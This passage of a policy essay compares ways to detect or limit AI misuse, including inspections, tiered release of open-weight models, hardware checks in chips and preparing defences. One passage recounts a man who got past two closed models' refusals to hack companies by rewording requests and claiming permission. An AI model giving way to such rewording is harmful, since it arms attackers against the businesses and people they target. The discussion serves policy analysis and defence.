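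Inspectors can also check a site continuously in person. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. This was possible because they had only one factory to watch. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility on average, and relies on equipment between visits.

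For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuously monitoring data such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns of use at cloud companies. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and additional visits when something looked unusual. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand one when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

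This could work for large data centres, where a forbidden training run takes many chips and a lot of electricity. It would reveal much less about someone fine-tuning a small model at home, because their computer uses about as much power as one running a video game.

### What frequent checks cost

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. In 1985, the IAEA planned around a ceiling of 5 percent on the chance of a false alarm. If each check had that chance and the checks were independent, a site checked once a year would average one false alarm every twenty years. Monthly checks would have about a 46 percent chance of producing at least one in a given year, and daily checks would produce about 18 a year.

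Somebody has to investigate each alarm. If investigators fall behind, the analysis takes longer and uses up some of the time saved by checking more often. Gan's model assumes that every finding is true, but Gan acknowledges that false findings could make an agreement harder to sustain.

Privacy is a greater obstacle to continuous monitoring than to occasional tests, because testing a model's abilities before release doesn't require reading users' conversations. Watching for misuse on a service means scanning those conversations, at least with automated tools, and most of the people whose requests a company scans have done nothing wrong. Extending this to private computers would mean searching everyone's machines for something a few people do. Activity that takes only minutes would require the most intrusive monitoring, which would also be the least likely to succeed.

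Governments and companies have secrets to protect too. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify an agreement can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not the risk of exposing secrets, so they could understate the burden on a government.

The cost of testing depends more on people than on computing. A successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42, but specialists had to build the simulated networks first. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would have to compete with those companies for the same people and keep revising its tests as AI improved.

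The number of models matters as much as the frequency of checks. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the law's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking the latest advances. They recommended raising the threshold or adding other criteria so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models.

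## Is timely detection the right goal?

Timely detection makes little sense as a goal for a model that anyone can already download, because someone can finish misusing it before anybody notices. Some critics would instead use the time before an ability spreads to strengthen defences. Others would withhold the most dangerous models or build checks into the chips that run them. Still others think it is already too late to contain hacking ability.

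### Preparing instead of catching

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new pathogens. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep models with these capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and improving safeguards.

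Toner objects that although building the best model costs more each year, matching a particular level of ability rapidly gets cheaper once one developer has reached it. A task that once needed a world-class cluster, she writes, can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can therefore follow the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, they have to watch more people every year.

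Falling prices support her view. Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites Stanford figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That means it halved about every three months. Training costs have not fallen as much, but someone who downloads weights doesn't pay for training.

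Toner illustrates the difference from the nuclear case by imagining a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up scrutinising everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would keep the timeline but use it to plan defenses. She calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", and wants defenders to finish preparing before a misuser can start. Unlike inspectors, who have to find a misuser before the misuser finishes, they can do this without finding anyone. For hacking, this might mean training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models' new abilities into common security software. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that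 work against many pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay open release. She supports the current practice of keeping the most advanced models closed for months or years, but rejects trying to hold back an ability indefinitely. The second is better forecasting, because defenders can start preparing once they see an ability coming. When OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

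The main difficulty is that some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says a few weeks might have been enough for software makers to fix the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, but vaccines and stockpiles take much longer. If open-weight models caught up in biology as quickly as they have in hacking, defenders would have only months.

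Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who also favour stronger defences, admit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that defenders may also waste the time they get. Legislators would have to provide money, and many agencies, companies and local bodies would have to work together, which is much harder than giving orders to a handful of AI companies. The US government is not known for doing this well, and Kapoor and Narayanan call its record so far underwhelming.

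Toner doesn't claim that her approach will be enough, and she dislikes the odds if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Withholding what nobody can recall

If nothing done after release can be timely, the important decision is whether to release the model at all. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open image-generation models because they can use them offline, where there is little chance of detection. Stephen Casper, who researches model safeguards, gives this example in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

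Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose releasing models in tiers according to how safe their developers can show them to be. Anyone could still download most models. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting with a model without obtaining its weights. If none of these options was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

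Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could make its argument in a safety case, a document that sets out specific claims about a model's safety, the evidence for them and the reasoning connecting the two.

At present, developers decide for themselves how to test their models before release. As a test before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as it could make it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

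The tiers follow the same logic as Cochran's case for keeping bomb quantities of plutonium out of most states. The middle tier is a weak point, because a leak by one vetted researcher would have the same effect as publishing the model.

A larger problem is that no single government controls every developer. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Safer models might attract legitimate users, but misusers would have no reason to switch.

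China might still agree to some limits. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

The United States tried restricting closed models in June 2026, with little preparation. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

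Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that sudden bans will discourage disclosure. If a company discovered a dangerous biological ability in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell the government, which would lose time to prepare. They want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, on the assumption that the built-in safeguards will fail, so that officials have an alternative to a ban when a dangerous model appears. They concede that the bar for clearing an open-weight model might be prohibitively high.

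Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to escalate. To keep an ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. Thresholds are a partial answer, because everyone knows in advance where restriction begins. But if Toner is right about falling costs, more developers will cross the same threshold each year.

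### What open weights are good for

Withholding models also has drawbacks. Casper spends much of his time trying to reduce the risks of open-weight models, yet he thinks it is hard to overstate their benefits. These models "diffuse power and influence", and outside researchers can examine them directly. The Waterloo-led tampering study, for instance, needed the weights of all 21 models it tested.

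In a summer 2026 open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. The June shutdown illustrates the point, since Anthropic's customers abruptly lost two models through no fault of their own. A company running downloaded weights could have carried on.

Open-weight models can also save money. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told US lawmakers that companies across many sectors benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members have a commercial interest in the outcome, and independent figures are scarce, so Özcan and colleagues rely on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2 percent to national GDPs. This is only a rough guide, because software and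 model weights are different.

The benefits of open weights may matter most in poorer countries. Gomes cites a study which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, a health ministry might have to choose between sending its data abroad and running a small downloaded model on ordinary servers. It can adapt the downloaded model to local languages and rules. If governments restricted open weights, the ministry would depend more on foreign companies.

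These benefits don't require every model to be open. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Tiered release could preserve most of the benefits if regulators could separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, which looks more feasible for biology than for hacking.

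### Checks built into the chips

Gomes argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative can make misuse harder to detect, because people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, which leave fewer records. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools.

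Both examples show people evading restrictions, but neither involves restricted weights. Someone who runs a published model at home is already unmonitored, so keeping weights open does not make that person easier to watch. The argument is stronger for legitimate users, who might otherwise have stayed with a service that keeps records.

Gomes would put the checks in the hardware, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. One design, called FlexHEG, adds a tamper-resistant enclosure and a separate processor that verifies whether a chip is following agreed rules. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a set limit without revealing the model. Gomes proposes starting with three rules:

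- **Training records:** any training run above a set size leaves a signed record of the computing and chips used.
- **Controlled copies:** the most capable models run only on verified installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- **Regular check-ins:** chips periodically prove that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they miss a check.

The check-ins are the closest equivalent to the IAEA's inspection intervals, although Gomes doesn't say how often they should happen. The training records would miss a lot of misuse, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, as Gomes acknowledges, and would probably fall below the reporting threshold. Controlled copying suits closed models better than open ones, because developers publish weights so that other people can copy them.

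Older chips are another obstacle because they will keep working for years without any of these checks. Gomes compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries gradually phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. But each reduction helped the ozone layer, whereas someone misusing AI needs access to only one set of unchecked chips. Gomes is right that a partial system would still make evasion harder, particularly for projects that need thousands of new chips.

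Some legitimate systems, including military ones, are not always connected to the internet. Their chips could check a locally stored licence that somebody would renew periodically. This is less intrusive than continuous reporting, but a misuser could keep using the chips until the next renewal.

The technology isn't ready for the largest models either. Most existing systems for protecting and verifying computation run on general-purpose processors, and in one test with DeepSeek models, AI chips were on average 12 times as fast as those processors.

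Governments could also abuse chip controls to monitor research, favour particular companies or cut off political opponents. Even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement action, just as more than one person must authorise the use of some nuclear weapons. Independent auditors would review the records, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them.

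Gomes suggests that an international body modelled partly on the IAEA set those rules, with regional authorities so that poorer countries are not merely inspected by others. He considers adoption a greater obstacle than the engineering. Governments could encourage chipmakers to build in the checks by easing export controls on chips that have them, but negotiating an international agreement and replacing existing chips would take far longer than the present capability lag.

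### Has hacking ability already spread too far?

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI was rapidly changing the risk of cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They urged organisations to take unnecessary systems offline, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for break-ins. They said this advice was not new but had become urgent.

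Four days later, Uren (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, written for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. He called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on security instead. He presented this as the thinking behind the agencies' warning, but their statement doesn't mention open-weight models or say that containment has failed.

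Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa with little apparent skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past those by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks the same man could now do this with an open-weight model on his own computer. He adds that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security testing without knowing the user's intent.

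Both of those models were closed, so the case is better evidence that developers miss misuse on their own services than that open weights have made containment impossible. But if developers miss it there, inspectors are unlikely to spot it on private machines.

In June, Uren conceded that open-weight models were still weaker at finding and exploiting software flaws. He had told governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Less than five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Models of that size still need dozens of specialised chips, so they cannot yet run on a desktop computer.

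His argument is convincing for abilities that are already public. It applies less to abilities that only closed models have, because a delay could still give defenders time to prepare. It is also hard to apply to biology, where a model is only part of what a misuser needs.

Past experience gives some reason to think defenders can adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that automated tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years. Defenders came to benefit greatly from them, partly because they know their own systems better than intruders do. But earlier changes were disruptive, and teenagers brought down major websites before security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

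### What a government would do with four months

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and officials expect an open-weight model to match it in four months. Officials would use that time differently under each of the four approaches.

| Approach | What the government does before the ability spreads | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing (Toner) | Warns likely targets, funds defences and helps defenders use the best models | Defences that take longer than four months |
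| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Tests models before release and restricts those above a threshold | A developer in a country that doesn't take part |
| Hardware checks (Gomes) | Starts pilot programmes and negotiates shared rules for new chips | Older chips, and the years an agreement would take |
| Assuming it will spread (Uren) | Tightens security across government and business | Systems that nobody can update or replace quickly |

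Toner and Uren recommend that officials do much the same work on hacking. But Toner would still welcome a delay in open release to allow more time, while Uren thinks trying to contain these models is futile. Testing for tiered release would also help defenders prepare, because they could learn from the results what to expect. But tiered release and preparation conflict if developers come to see every test as the first step towards a ban and stop volunteering information.

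The best use of the four months also depends on the threat. Software makers can fix many flaws within weeks, so even a short warning is valuable. For biology, four months is too short to build most defences, which strengthens the case for withholding a dangerous model. It also means that work on defences has to start before such a model exists. Governments could begin screening synthetic DNA orders, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment now, and these measures would also help against outbreaks unrelated to AI.
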